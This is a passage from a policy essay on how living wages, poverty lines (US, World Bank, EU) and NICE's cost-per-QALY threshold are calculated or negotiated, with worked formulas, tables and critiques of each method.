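The rate had fallen behind the budget partly because the Living Wage Commission had declined to use the public's 2022 list, suspecting that the pandemic had changed people's expectations only temporarily. The 2024 groups confirmed many of the changes and added others, and the relevant part of their list cost 19 per cent more than the 2021 list at current prices. The Commission's caution was reasonable at the time, but it meant that a committee overruled the public groups on the question they exist to answer. The limit on increases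 then delayed the correction.

The Living Wage Commission reviewed its method over the following year. The Resolution Foundation's *Calculating the Real Living Wage* (2026) introduced a "blended" rate, which is the average of two calculations. One uses the Minimum Income Standard, and the other uses relative poverty thresholds, which depend on other households' incomes. Half of the method therefore no longer starts from a list of needs, and the rate can rise with typical incomes even if nothing on the list becomes more expensive.

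The new rates, announced on 15 October 2026, are £14.10 an hour for the UK and £15.45 for London, both up 65p. Jones (2026) reports in *Increases to Real Living Wage hourly rates* that almost 17,000 employers take part and almost half a million workers are due a rise. The UK rate is £1.39 above the statutory minimum of £12.71, or about £2,700 a year before tax for someone working 37.5 hours a week. The gap will narrow to 89p when the statutory rate rises to £13.21 in April 2027.

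### Families that the average does not fit

A single rate has to serve households with very different costs. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation calculates what several kinds of household outside London would have to earn to reach the Minimum Income Standard if every adult worked full-time. The table converts its annual figures into hourly pay. Households with children have one of pre-school age and one at primary school.

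| Household | Earnings needed per adult | Equivalent hourly pay | Share of the standard reached on £12.71 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple without children | £22,400 | £11.46 | 112% |
| Single adult | £31,500 | £16.11 | 73% |
| Couple with two children | £38,700 | £19.79 | 80% |
| Lone parent with two children | £67,600 | £34.57 | 67% |

The lone parent's figure is so high partly because full-time childcare costs £272 a week and partly because benefits fall as earnings rise, so the family keeps only part of each extra pound.

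A single adult who works full-time for £14.10 an hour earns about £27,600 a year, almost £4,000 less than the Minimum Income Standard requires. An employer can therefore pay the Real Living Wage to someone whose income is still below what the public groups consider the minimum. This doesn't prove that either calculation contains a mistake, because the two differ in their rents and other details, and half of the new rate comes from poverty thresholds. The public groups also assume reasonably good health and leave out the extra costs of a disability.

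Defenders of an average can reply that employers should not pay people according to how many children they have. A company that did so would have a reason to avoid hiring parents, and two people doing the same job would earn different wages. The state can support children through benefits instead. This is a good argument for one rate, but anyone who makes it must accept that no single wage, even one called a living wage, can guarantee every family a decent life.

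### Local costs and the Anker method

The Real Living Wage adjusts for local prices only by setting a separate rate for London. The main Minimum Income Standard describes life in towns and cities and uses rents from the East Midlands, which are middling to low. Its researchers have made separate budgets for places such as remote rural Scotland. Some living wage campaigns calculate rates for much smaller areas. BC Policy Solutions' *The 2026 living wage for Metro Vancouver is now $28.55* (2026) reports a rate for one Canadian city region, C$10.30 above the provincial minimum wage.

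More local rates would fit people's costs better, but a company with branches in fifty towns would have to track fifty wages. Local rates would also pay people less for the same work in poorer places. Whoever calculates a local rate still has to decide what to do when something is scarce. The London calculation assumes that 53 per cent of single adults without children share a home, because one-bedroom flats there are expensive and hard to find. This lowers the wage they are calculated to need. In the Minimum Income Standard, the shortage of social housing raised the estimate of what people need, because the groups replaced it with something more expensive.

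The economist Richard Anker and the statistician Martha Anker developed a method for estimating living wages in many countries, including ones where official data are poor. Researchers choose a family size typical of the area and price a cheap but nutritious diet at local markets. They visit homes to find out what basic, decent housing costs. They estimate the cost of other needs, such as clothing, transport, health care and schooling, largely from surveys of household spending. They then add a small margin for emergencies, usually 5 per cent.

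The method divides this total by the typical number of full-time equivalent workers per family, as Cominetti and Murphy note. For example, if a family needs $400 a month, the 5% margin raises this to $420. With 1.6 workers, each must take home $262.50, and the researchers add any taxes to that.

The Anker method relies on researchers and published standards for much of what the British groups decide by discussion. This makes estimates for different countries easier to compare, which helps companies that buy from farms and factories in several countries, but it gives local residents less say in what counts as decent. Another problem is that the estimated living wage falls when low pay forces more members of a family to take jobs, because the cost of living is divided among more workers.

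### Jobs and the 2024 international agreement

Employers' most serious objection is that a household's costs don't show what a business can pay. In 2025 the Real Living Wage rose by 6.7 per cent while hiring was weak and employers were already paying higher National Insurance. The Low Pay Commission would have had to consider whether such a rise put jobs at risk. Katherine Chapman, the Living Wage Foundation's director, presented this difference as a strength, saying in *Real Living Wage Rates Increase to £13.45 in UK* that the rate depended "solely on what is needed to cover rising living costs".

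This was not quite true, because the limit on yearly increases had kept the rate below the calculated cost. The Living Wage Commission uses that limit to prevent "unmanageable" changes, so it gives some weight to what employers can cope with, but it doesn't estimate how many jobs would be lost at a given rate.

Supporters can also point out that the scheme is voluntary, so an employer who would have to dismiss staff can stay out. Cardiff Business School's *The Real Living Wage as Civil Regulation* (2025) estimates that more than half a million workers have gained about £3.85 billion in extra pay from the scheme since 2011. Among staff who had earned less than the rate before their employer joined, the median rise in hourly pay was 9 per cent. The gains are substantial, but employers who expect to cope with higher wages are the most likely to join. Their experience is therefore a poor guide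 to what would happen if the law required every employer to pay the rate, and workers at firms that stay out gain nothing directly.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions all vote, dealt with the objection by separating the estimate from the wage. In February 2024, experts from all three groups agreed on a definition of a living wage that resembles the UN Global Compact's and takes each country's circumstances into account. The ILO's governing body endorsed the agreement the following month.

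Under the agreement, researchers should estimate workers' needs with sound data and open methods, and consult employers' and workers' organisations. Those who set wages should then weigh the estimate against economic factors such as productivity and employment, preferably through negotiation. Researchers can use the Anker method to produce the estimate, but not to decide how much weight it should get.

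The agreement gave unions international recognition that wages should cover a family's needs, and gave employers an assurance that a budget alone would not determine pay. Both could sign because it contains no figure and requires no particular method for calculating one. It encourages countries to move gradually from minimum wages towards living wages but sets no deadline, so a government can endorse the principle and still keep its legal minimum well below what a family needs.

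## Formulas: how poverty lines are drawn and updated

A poverty line is the income below which statisticians count a person as poor. Governments use these lines to track poverty from year to year and, in some countries, to decide who qualifies for help. If a committee chose a new line every year, nobody could tell whether poverty had changed or only the committee's opinion. Statistical offices therefore tend to fix a method and use it to calculate each new line. The United States adjusts an old budget for inflation, the World Bank bases its line on those of poor countries, and the European Union uses a share of typical income.

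### Food times three

Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the US Social Security Administration, worked out the American line in 1963 and 1964. She wanted to compare the risk of hardship among different groups of families with children, and did not set out to define poverty for the whole country. She could not draw up a full household budget, of the kind behind a living wage, because experts had accepted standards of adequacy only for food. Fisher (1992), in *The Development and History of the Poverty Thresholds*, describes how she got from food to everything else:

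1. She took the cost of the Department of Agriculture's "economy" food plan, its cheapest, for each size and type of family.
2. She found in a 1955 survey that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food, on average.
3. She assumed that a family short of money would cut food and other spending by the same proportion, so food would remain a third of the total.
4. She therefore multiplied the cost of the food plan by three.

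For a family of four in 1963, this gave about $3,130 a year, or roughly $20 a week for food and $40 for everything else.

The one-third share is an average for families at all income levels, and Orshansky did not claim that poor families spent their money this way. The economy plan was only for "temporary or emergency use", and families who spent that little had about one chance in ten of a good diet. The department's next cheapest plan would have put the line for a family of four at $4,005. Another government survey implied a multiplier of just over four, but Orshansky preferred the survey that asked about food in more detail. The more expensive plan and a multiplier of four would have given about $5,340, 71 per cent more than the line she is known for. She claimed only that the thresholds showed "how much, on an average, is too little".

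In May 1965 the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty, adopted the lower set of thresholds as its working definition. Officials at first adjusted the thresholds in line with the cost of the food plan, which did not change between 1966 and 1967 even though other prices rose. In 1968 the Social Security Administration proposed recalculating the line with a newer food plan that cost 8 per cent more. Technical staff from several agencies agreed, and they also discussed a newer multiplier. Together, the new plan and multiplier would have raised the line by 25 to 30 per cent.

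Several of the agencies then rejected what their staff had agreed to. The Office of Economic Opportunity used the line to decide who could join some of its programmes, so a higher one would have affected its budgets and rules. The Bureau of the Budget ordered no change that year. In 1969 a committee decided to keep the 1963 thresholds and raise them in line with overall consumer prices, and the Bureau made the result the government's official statistical definition of poverty. Another group of officials recommended in 1973 that the government update the food plan and the multiplier every ten years, but the government never did.

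Food now takes only about an eighth of the average American household's spending, so Orshansky's reasoning would call for a multiplier of eight. The official line for two adults and two children was $32,649 in 2025. Multiplying a third of that by eight gives about $87,000, which few people would call poverty, so a new multiplier alone can't repair the method. As a country grows richer, the share it spends on food falls, so the multiplier rises and the line climbs with general living standards. Updating the line only for prices, by contrast, ignores any change since the 1960s in what a family needs to get by. To choose between these methods, a government has to decide whether being poor means lacking certain goods or falling too far behind other people.

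### A second American measure

Another problem with the official measure is that it counts only cash income before tax, so Congress could double food assistance without moving anyone above the line. In 1995 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences proposed a new measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026) lists the panel's main suggestions: basing the line on the cost of food, clothing, shelter and utilities plus a little extra, adjusting it for local costs, using a broader definition of a family, and taking account of medical bills and the costs of going to work. The Census Bureau published the first results from this approach, called the Supplemental Poverty Measure, in 2011.

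The supplemental line starts from what households with children around the middle of the spending range spend on basics, which now include phone and internet service. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Research Poverty Thresholds* sets out the formula, which before adjustments for housing, location and family size comes to:

line = 0.83 × 1.2 × median spending on basics

The factor of 1.2 allows for other needs, such as household supplies. Since 0.83 × 1.2 is 0.996, the line almost equals what a typical family spends on the basics alone. To see whether a family reaches the line, the Census Bureau adds tax credits and benefits such as food assistance to the family's cash income, then subtracts taxes, medical bills, childcare and work expenses.

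The table compares the two measures for 2025, with thresholds from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 Research Supplemental Poverty Measure Thresholds* (2026) and poverty rates from the Congressional Research Service.

| | Official measure | Supplemental measure |
|---|---|---|
| Line for two adults and two children | $32,649 | $34,326 (owners without a mortgage) to $41,701 (renters) |
| Everyone | 10.2% | 13.1% |
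| Under 18 | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 18 to 64 | 9.2% | 12.3% |
| 65 and over | 9.8% | 15.4% |

Older people look much poorer on the supplemental measure mainly because they have the highest medical bills.

The 1995 panel recommended a line between 78 and 83 per cent of median spending. When officials revised the method in 2020, they chose 83 per cent partly because it gave the poverty rate closest to the one already published for 2019. This avoided a sudden jump in the statistics, but no new finding about need supports 83 per cent over 80. In July 2026 the Bureau corrected errors in how it had estimated non-cash benefits and lowered the figure to 82 per cent. According to *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026), the corrected poverty rates differ from the old ones by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

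Because the supplemental line follows recent spending, it can also rise for reasons that have little to do with hardship. It rose by more than 5 per cent in 2024, while the prices of the basics rose by 4 per cent. The rest of the increase came from spending growth between 2018 and 2023, some of which may have been a temporary effect of pandemic relief. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, expected this to add up to 1.2 million people to the number in poverty.

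The government added the new measure without dropping the old one, whose record goes back to 1959. A version of the official line also helps to determine who can get public assistance, so replacing it would benefit some people and hurt others, as the Office of Economic Opportunity had realised in 1968. Statisticians can revise the supplemental measure as their data improve because no one's benefits depend on it. But having two measures lets politicians pick the more flattering one. In 2025 the official poverty rate fell to the lowest level on record, while the supplemental rate did not change.

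### The World Bank's $3 a day

National poverty lines range from about $1.50 a day in Uganda to more than $30 in France, even after adjusting for prices, so adding up national poverty counts would not give a meaningful world total. In 1990 researchers found that the lines of six very poor countries were each worth about $1 a day, and this became the basis of the World Bank's "dollar a day" line. The Bank still defines a person anywhere as extremely poor if they would count as poor by the typical standard of the poorest countries.

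To compare currencies, the World Bank uses purchasing power parities (PPPs), which are conversion rates based on what money buys. If goods that cost $1 in the United States cost 200 francs in another country, then 200 francs are worth one "international dollar", whatever the market exchange rate. The Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains the latest calculation. The Bank took the national poverty lines that 23 countries set when they had low incomes, converted them into international dollars at 2021 prices and found the median, which was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04. It rounded this to $3.00, which replaced the previous line of $2.15.

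Many countries have several poverty lines for different regions or household sizes, so the Bank first works out a single equivalent. Ethiopia's official poverty rate in 2015, for example, was 23.5 per cent. In the Bank's data, 23.5 per cent of Ethiopians consumed $2.59 a day or less, so the Bank treats $2.59 as Ethiopia's line.

The update raised the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, although nobody had become poorer. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) separates the causes. US inflation alone would have raised the line from $2.15 to $2.38, and the new PPPs would have brought it to $2.46. Most of the remaining 54-cent increase to $3 came from higher national lines. The update also included new income data, which reduced poverty at any given line, as the 2024 estimates show.

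| Poverty line | Income data | People below the line in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.15 (2017 prices) | Old | 692 million |
| $2.38 (the old line plus inflation) | New | about 540 million |
| $3.00 (2021 prices) | New | 817 million |

If the poverty line had stayed constant in real terms, the new data would have cut the number of people counted as poor by about 150 million, partly because a better survey in India recorded more consumption. Raising the line then added about 280 million. Between $2.40 and $3.00, each extra cent adds about 4.5 million people on average, so rounding $3.04 down to $3.00 may have left out some 18 million.

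The national lines rose mostly because several countries, mainly in West Africa, had improved their household surveys. More detailed questions picked up spending that earlier surveys had missed, especially on things other than food. Governments use recorded spending to decide how much a poor household needs for non-food items, so their poverty lines rose too, with Mali's going from $1.95 to $3.41. World Bank researchers attribute the change to better measurement of basic needs rather than "rising ambitions".

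This explanation is convincing for Mali, where recorded consumption and the poverty line rose together. But the new international line also applies to countries that still use older surveys, where recorded consumption has not risen. Some people there may now count as extremely poor only because West African countries improved their survey questions.

Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues (2025) found in *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* that some low-income countries' lines cluster around $2.00 and others around $3.40. The median could therefore shift a long way if a few countries moved from one cluster to the other, although other ways of averaging the current lines gave similar results.

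### Critics of the international line

The economist Sanjay Reddy and the philosopher Thomas Pogge argued in *How Not to Count the Poor* (2010) that the Bank's line does not correspond to any definite set of human needs. They also objected to general PPPs, which include the prices of many things poor people rarely buy. Suppose that in some country food costs 60 per cent of the American price, services cost 20 per cent, and the average is 40 per cent. Someone at the $3 line then has $1.20 at the market exchange rate, which buys only as much food as $2 would in the United States. Reddy and Pogge wanted each country to price the same basic capabilities, such as being adequately nourished, in its own currency.

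The Bank can reply that its formula already accounts for needs, because low-income countries typically base their national lines on the cost of a food basket plus an allowance for other essentials. This answers the first objection better than the second. Burkina Faso's line may describe what people need there, but the Bank still has to use PPPs to apply it in Bangladesh. The Bank advises governments to use their own national lines for domestic policy.

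In *Absolute Poverty* (2017), the economic historian Robert Allen tried to draw a poverty line without PPPs. He calculated the cheapest combination of local foods that would meet a given set of nutritional requirements, then added the cost of housing, clothing and fuel, with more for cold climates. He found much more poverty than the Bank did, especially in Asia. His method ties the line to specific needs, but someone still has to choose the nutritional requirements, and a diet that provides only enough calories is much cheaper than one that also contains enough vitamins. The method also doesn't require that people would want to eat either diet.

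Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, objected mainly to the level of the World Bank's poverty line. In a 2020 report, *The Parlous State of Poverty Eradication*, Alston argued that the line was far too low for a life with dignity and that it let governments celebrate progress that looked much weaker at higher lines. The Bank's figures partly support the second claim. The Bank also publishes a line typical of upper-middle-income countries, now $8.30 a day, and about 3.8 billion people were below it in 2022, compared with 3.7 billion in 1990. But the world's population grew by half over that period, so the share below that line fell substantially.

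The World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* defends a very low line, though not necessarily one of exactly $3 a day, and concedes that any line is somewhat arbitrary. It argues that ending extreme poverty is still an ambitious goal, since an estimated 824 million people, a tenth of humanity, were below the line in 2024 (World Bank, 2026). It also argues that a low line directs attention to those in greatest need. A line of $30 a day would draw attention to countries such as Slovakia and Hungary, which have the largest shares of people just below it.

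The second argument is a reason to keep the low line, but not a reason to reject adding a higher one, as two recent proposals would do. The argument also depends on counting everyone below the line equally. A statistic that measures how far below the line people are can use a high standard and still give most weight to the poorest. The Bank already publishes one, based on the average shortfall from $28 a day.

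### How a recession can reduce poverty

The European Union counts people as "at risk of poverty" if their household's disposable income, adjusted for household size, is below 60 per cent of the national median. This formula uses neither food baskets nor PPPs. Such relative lines are based on the idea that people need more to take part in a richer society. Fisher notes that the sociologist Peter Townsend had proposed half the median for Britain in 1962. The choice between 50 and 60 per cent is a matter of convention, and no survey could show which is correct.

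No committee has to update a relative line, but it can give odd results over short periods. Imagine a country of five people, one of whom is a pensioner whose income barely changes in a recession.

| | Before the recession | After the recession |
|---|---|---|
| Pensioner | €11,000 | €10,800 |
| Second person | €15,000 | €13,500 |
| Third person (the median) | €20,000 | €17,000 |
| Fourth person | €30,000 | €25,000 |
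| Fifth person | €50,000 | €42,000 |
| Poverty line (60% of the median) | €12,000 | €10,200 |
| Poverty rate | 20% | 0% |

Everyone has become poorer, including the pensioner, yet measured poverty has disappeared. Something similar happened in Britain in 2010–11, when median income fell and the official number of children in relative poverty dropped by about 300,000. In a boom, relative poverty can rise even while the poorest people's incomes grow.

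Statisticians can correct for this by also publishing an "anchored" rate, which keeps the line at an earlier year's level and adjusts it only for inflation. With the line held at €12,000, the pensioner would still count as poor. The EU publishes an anchored rate and a measure of how many people cannot afford things such as adequate heating. An anchored line is better for judging the effects of a recession, but if statisticians kept it for decades, it would become as dated as the American one.

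A government could eliminate relative poverty if the line is based on the median, though critics sometimes say this is impossible. Before the recession in the example, an extra €1,000 a year would have brought the pensioner up to the line without changing the median.

### The case for and against fixed formulas

A fixed formula protects poverty statistics from political manipulation. A minister who wants to report less poverty before an election can't quietly lower the line, and anyone with the survey data can check the official result. The American poverty series is useful largely because officials have changed the method so little. A commission would struggle to offer the same assurance, because its members could always have political reasons for changing their minds.

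A predictable rule may still produce unpredictable results. The World Bank used the same basic method to update its poverty line in 2022 and 2025. When the line moved from $1.90 to $2.15 in 2022, measured global poverty fell slightly, from 9.3 to 9.1 per cent, according to Development Initiatives. The 2025 update added 125 million people to the number counted as poor. The UK minimum wage target of two-thirds of median pay was similarly affected when a new pay survey raised the median, but the Low Pay Commission could later use its judgement to depart from the target. Statisticians who follow a formula can't do that unless someone changes the rule.

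A formula can also leave no one responsible for the judgements in it. After 1969, the Census Bureau published American poverty statistics, but no agency had primary responsibility for maintaining the definition of poverty. The 1963 food budget stayed in place unless agencies with budgets to protect agreed to change it. Similarly, no one at the World Bank had to decide that $2.15 had been too low. West African governments had revised their poverty lines for domestic reasons, and the formula turned their choices into a global standard.

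Agencies can limit the disruption by setting a date for each revision and recalculating past figures at the same time. The American officials who in 1973 proposed updates every ten years also wanted to recalculate the previous decade's figures. The World Bank recalculates its figures back to 1990 and lets users compare old and new price data. Its new series put extreme poverty six percentage points higher in 1990 but only 1.5 points higher in 2022. The update therefore raised the estimated number of poor people but made past progress look faster, because the estimated number who had escaped extreme poverty since 1990 rose from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion.

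The Bank can recalculate past poverty rates when the line changes, but a target set for the future still changes in meaning. The United Nations aims to end extreme poverty by 2030, and the Bank aims to reduce it to 3 per cent or less. In 2016 a commission appointed by the Bank and chaired by the economist Anthony Atkinson advised it not to adopt new PPPs before 2030, so that the goal would keep its meaning. The Bank has since adopted new PPPs twice. It now expects about 9 per cent of people to be below the $3 line in 2030, so the world would miss the target by a wide margin, as it was already on course to do under the old line.

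## Bargaining: how a price is put on a year of healthy life

A health service with a fixed budget can't buy every treatment that works, so someone has to decide how much to pay for a given improvement in health. In England this is largely the job of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body that assesses new medicines for the National Health Service (NHS). When NICE recommends a medicine, the NHS has a legal duty to fund it, normally within three months. For more than twenty years NICE's usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. In April 2026 the limit rose to between £25,000 and £35,000, because the British government had promised the increase to the United States in a trade deal.

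### The cost of one more healthy year

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and two years in a state of health valued at 0.5 also count as one QALY. The values come from surveys in which thousands of members of the public judge how good different states of health would be.

A committee then compares the new treatment with the current one:

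cost per QALY gained = (cost of new treatment − cost of current treatment) ÷ (QALYs from new treatment − QALYs from current treatment)

Suppose the current treatment costs £5,000 per patient and gives 3 QALYs, while a new drug costs £38,000 and gives 4. The drug costs an extra £33,000 per QALY gained, a figure economists call the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. It would meet a limit of £35,000 per QALY but not one of £30,000.

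The committees use judgment in applying the range. Under the old range, they usually recommended treatments that cost less than £20,000 per QALY. Above that, they had to consider how uncertain the evidence was and whether the QALY missed some of the benefits, and above £30,000 they needed an especially strong case. Past decisions suggest that a treatment costing about £40,000 per QALY was as likely to be rejected as approved.

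According to NICE (2025), its committees recommend 91 per cent of the medicines they evaluate, or around 70 a year. Even with so few rejections, the limit affects what the NHS pays for medicines it would have bought anyway, because manufacturers know the limit and can set their prices to meet it. If a medicine adds half a QALY, a limit of £30,000 allows a company to charge £15,000 more than the current treatment costs, and a limit of £35,000 allows £17,500.

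### Where £20,000 to £30,000 came from

When the government set up NICE in 1999, it specified no threshold, and NICE's committees at first used their own judgment in each case. NICE adopted the range in 2004. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) says the range reflected patterns in the committees' past decisions and was "a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access". *The social value of a QALY* traces the figures to experts' best guesses when NICE began. Both accounts can be true, because the early committees had little but expert opinion to go on. On either account, NICE turned its past decisions into a standard for later ones without first checking whether they were right.

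A committee of MPs complained in 2008 that the threshold was "not based on empirical research" and had no direct connection to the NHS budget. Local health bodies told the MPs that they struggled to afford what NICE recommended, and HSJ, a magazine for health managers, reported that these bodies tended to use £20,000 per QALY as their own limit. Drug companies and patient groups wanted NICE to be more generous. The MPs proposed that a separate body, similar to the Low Pay Commission and with members from NICE, the government and the local NHS, should set the threshold. However, NICE's own board kept the power to change the range.

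NICE did make exceptions. In 2008 it rejected several drugs for late-stage cancer, which led to public and political protest. The following year it began to give extra weight to treatments that extended the lives of dying patients, which raised the limit for those treatments to £50,000 per QALY. *NICE and Fair?*, a study of NICE's policies from 1999 to 2018, found that NICE never gave an empirical or theoretical basis for its criteria for the extra weight. NICE has since replaced those criteria. In 2017 it set a limit of £100,000 for medicines for very rare diseases, and allowed up to £300,000 for those with the largest benefits.

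There may be good reasons to favour dying patients or people with rare diseases. But these patients and their doctors could also point to a drug that NICE had refused them. A patient who waits longer for an operation because the NHS has bought an expensive drug will probably never know the reason.

### What people would pay and what other patients lose

One way to justify a threshold is to ask how much other spending people would give up for better health. If people would typically pay £60,000 for a QALY, a drug that provides one for £33,000 looks like good value. This approach makes sense for deciding how much a country should spend on health in total.

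The World Health Organization (WHO) once had a rule that also tied the value of health to income. It considered a treatment cost-effective if each year of healthy life cost less than three times a country's annual GDP per person, and very cost-effective if it cost less than GDP per person. Any government could easily calculate its own limit, but the limit did not reflect what the country could afford. In a country with a GDP of $2,000 per person, the upper limit would be $6,000. If the health budget were $50 per person, paying that much for one healthy year would use up the budget for 120 people. In the UK, where GDP per person is roughly £40,000, the upper limit would be about £120,000, or four times the top of NICE's old range. In 2016 WHO staff advised governments against using the rule to decide what to fund.

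The alternative is to ask how much health the NHS gives up elsewhere when it pays for a new drug. Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2013), in *Methods for the Estimation of the NICE Cost Effectiveness Threshold*, express this as:

net health gain = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ *k*)

Here *k* is the amount the NHS must withdraw from other services before patients lose one QALY. If *k* is £20,000, a drug that adds two QALYs for £40,000 brings no net gain, because other patients lose two QALYs.

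Claxton and colleagues argue that when the NHS budget is fixed, the amount people would pay for health should not affect which drugs the NHS buys. A QALY worth £60,000 to the patients who gain it is worth the same to those who lose it. A drug that gives some patients one QALY and takes two from others does net harm, whatever value people place on a QALY. They conclude that the level of the threshold is "not a value judgment but an empirical question".

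This follows only if the NHS should produce as many QALYs as possible and a QALY counts the same whoever receives it. People who want to give priority to the dying reject the second assumption. A government that wants to attract investment from drug companies has aims besides health. Both can still use evidence about *k* to estimate how much health other patients would lose if their preferences were followed.

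### The estimate of £12,936

To estimate *k*, Claxton and colleagues used the fact that 152 local bodies, called primary care trusts, controlled most health spending in England and did not all spend the same amounts. The researchers compared spending in 2008 with deaths between 2008 and 2010:

1. They estimated how a change in a trust's total budget affected its spending on each of 23 categories of disease.
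2. For the 11 categories with usable data on deaths, they estimated how much extra spending reduced mortality.
3. They converted the deaths avoided into years of life and adjusted these for quality of life.
4. They assumed that spending reduced the burden of illness by the same proportion as it reduced the years of life lost, and extended the average result to the other 12 categories.

The second step is difficult because areas with sicker residents receive more money, so a simple comparison could make health spending appear to increase deaths. The researchers therefore looked for social and economic characteristics of each area that predicted its spending but should have affected deaths only through that spending. Statistical tests supported their choice, but they acknowledged some remaining doubt.

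"Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence cost ..." (Claxton et al., 2015) gave a central estimate of one quality-adjusted life year lost for every £12,936 the NHS had to withdraw from other services. It put the probability that the true figure was below £20,000 at 89 per cent, and below £30,000 at 97 per cent. It also argued that the threshold should be lower than the central estimate, because setting it too high does more damage to health than setting it too low.

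The table applies several values of *k* to the drug that adds one QALY for £33,000.

| Spending that produces one QALY elsewhere in the NHS | QALYs other patients lose | Net effect of buying the drug |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 6.60 | −5.60 |
| £12,936 | 2.55 | −1.55 |
| £18,317 | 1.80 | −0.80 |
| £30,000 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| £35,000 | 0.94 | +0.06 |

The figure of £18,317 comes from an earlier version of the same research. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* (Zamora and Towse, 2023) explains that the estimates for individual diseases did not add up to the whole change in a trust's budget, so the researchers later scaled them up by 38 per cent. This lowered the central estimate by almost a third.

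Zamora and Towse also point out that the probabilities of 89 and 97 per cent cover only the statistical uncertainty about deaths, not the uncertainty about how to turn deaths into QALYs or about diseases without usable data on deaths. The estimate also depends on the assumption that a year's spending affects health only in that year. Claxton and colleagues considered many of these problems and judged that £12,936 was, if anything, too high. Zamora and Towse found several plausible sets of assumptions that would put the figure between £20,000 and £30,000.

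Later estimates by researchers from the same group were mostly lower, at £5,000 to £15,000 in 2019 and £5,000 to £10,000 in 2021. They add less support than they seem to, because they rely on the original method of converting deaths into QALYs, and an error in that method would bias all the estimates in the same direction.

Towse works for the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation that receives money from the pharmaceutical industry's trade association. But OHE's director of research was one of Claxton's co-authors, and several others on the team had done work for drug companies. An earlier critique from OHE accepted that the threshold should equal the cost of a QALY elsewhere in the NHS and disputed only the estimate.

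£12,936 is too uncertain to use as an exact limit, but the evidence makes it hard to justify raising the threshold, because even the critics' assumptions support the old range rather than a higher one. Price rises since 2008 would tend to raise *k*, but improvements in NHS productivity can lower it. A government therefore can't simply raise the threshold in line with inflation, and needs a new estimate if it wants a current figure.

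### What Britain and the United States exchanged

The increase came about for other reasons. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), which helps to fund OHE, wanted the government to double the threshold, arguing that some companies could not sell their products at the low prices the NHS paid. In August 2025 the industry and the government failed to agree on what share of their NHS sales revenue companies should repay under a scheme that limits spending on branded medicines. Companies cancelled or paused nearly £2 billion of planned investment in the UK that year, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors.

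President Trump was also threatening tariffs on imported medicines, which make up about a fifth of British goods exports to the United States by value (Tabahriti, Fick and Satija, 2026). His administration objected that Americans pay more for the same drugs than people in other rich countries. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in his office's *U.S. Government Announces Agreement in Principle with the United Kingdom* that American patients had been "forced to subsidize" medicines abroad.

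The two governments announced a preliminary deal on 1 December 2025. The American departments responsible for trade, commerce and health took part, and they are to review progress each year with the British business and health secretaries. USTR's *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026) contains the full terms, published in April. The main ones are:

| The UK agreed to | The US agreed to |
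|---|---|
| Raise NICE's threshold to £25,000 to £35,000 and pay 25% more for new medicines | Impose no tariffs on British medicines before 20 January 2029, if all major UK drug companies sign and keep agreements with US departments |
| Double spending on new medicines, from 0.3% of GDP in 2026 to 0.6% by 2036 | Impose no additional tariffs on British medical technology over the same period |
| Limit companies' repayments to 15% under the current scheme | Avoid designing its drug-price comparisons in ways that put the UK at a particular disadvantage |

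The UK also promised not to recover the extra money through bigger discounts or stricter limits on who can receive a medicine. The tariff exemption lasts about three years, while the spending targets continue until 2036. Either government can end the whole arrangement with six months' notice.

OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* asks whether any evidence lay behind the new range. The published terms include no calculation that leads to £35,000, but negotiators don't need one. The British side might have accepted a higher threshold in return for larger repayments from companies, or a lower one in return for faster growth in spending. Britain also had the weaker position, because it risked tariffs on a major export, while the American government could much more easily have done without changes to NICE's rules.

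Bargaining allowed the government to consider exports, jobs and investment, which NICE's duties do not cover. A deal that reduces health could still benefit the country if tariffs would have done more damage. Showing this requires estimates of both effects, but the government had not published its impact assessment by July 2026, when Cross, Claxton and Hill criticised the deal in the BMJ, a medical journal. They note in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no part in the deal but will have to pay for their share.

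The patients who will lose other care took no part in the negotiations either, and nobody can say in advance who they are. A risk threshold agreed between a government and an AI developer would have the same weakness, because the future victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic can't know beforehand that they will be harmed, so they can't send a negotiator.

### Ministers' power over NICE

The government had to change the law to keep its promise, because only NICE's board could alter the threshold. From 24 March 2026, new regulations allowed the health secretary to tell NICE what threshold to use when it assesses medicines and other technologies. NICE no longer has to consult the public about changes to its methods that result from these instructions. Ministers still can't tell NICE whether to recommend a particular product.

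The government received 203 responses to its proposals. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) records that 76 per cent of respondents opposed removing the duty to consult. The 57 per cent who disagreed that the new power should extend only to the threshold are harder to interpret, because they included people who wanted ministers to have no power at all and businesses that wanted them to have more. Many written answers raised concerns about political interference. The government went ahead without material changes.

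Its main argument was that elected ministers should decide how much public money goes to new medicines. This is reasonable, and similar to the Low Pay Commission's view that choosing a wage target is political. NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, also said it was right for the government to decide the level of health spending. But the Low Pay Commission showed ministers the likely job losses at eleven possible targets, and the new regulations require no similar analysis for the threshold. OHE supports a role for ministers and wants a formal process for them to receive and review evidence before any further change.

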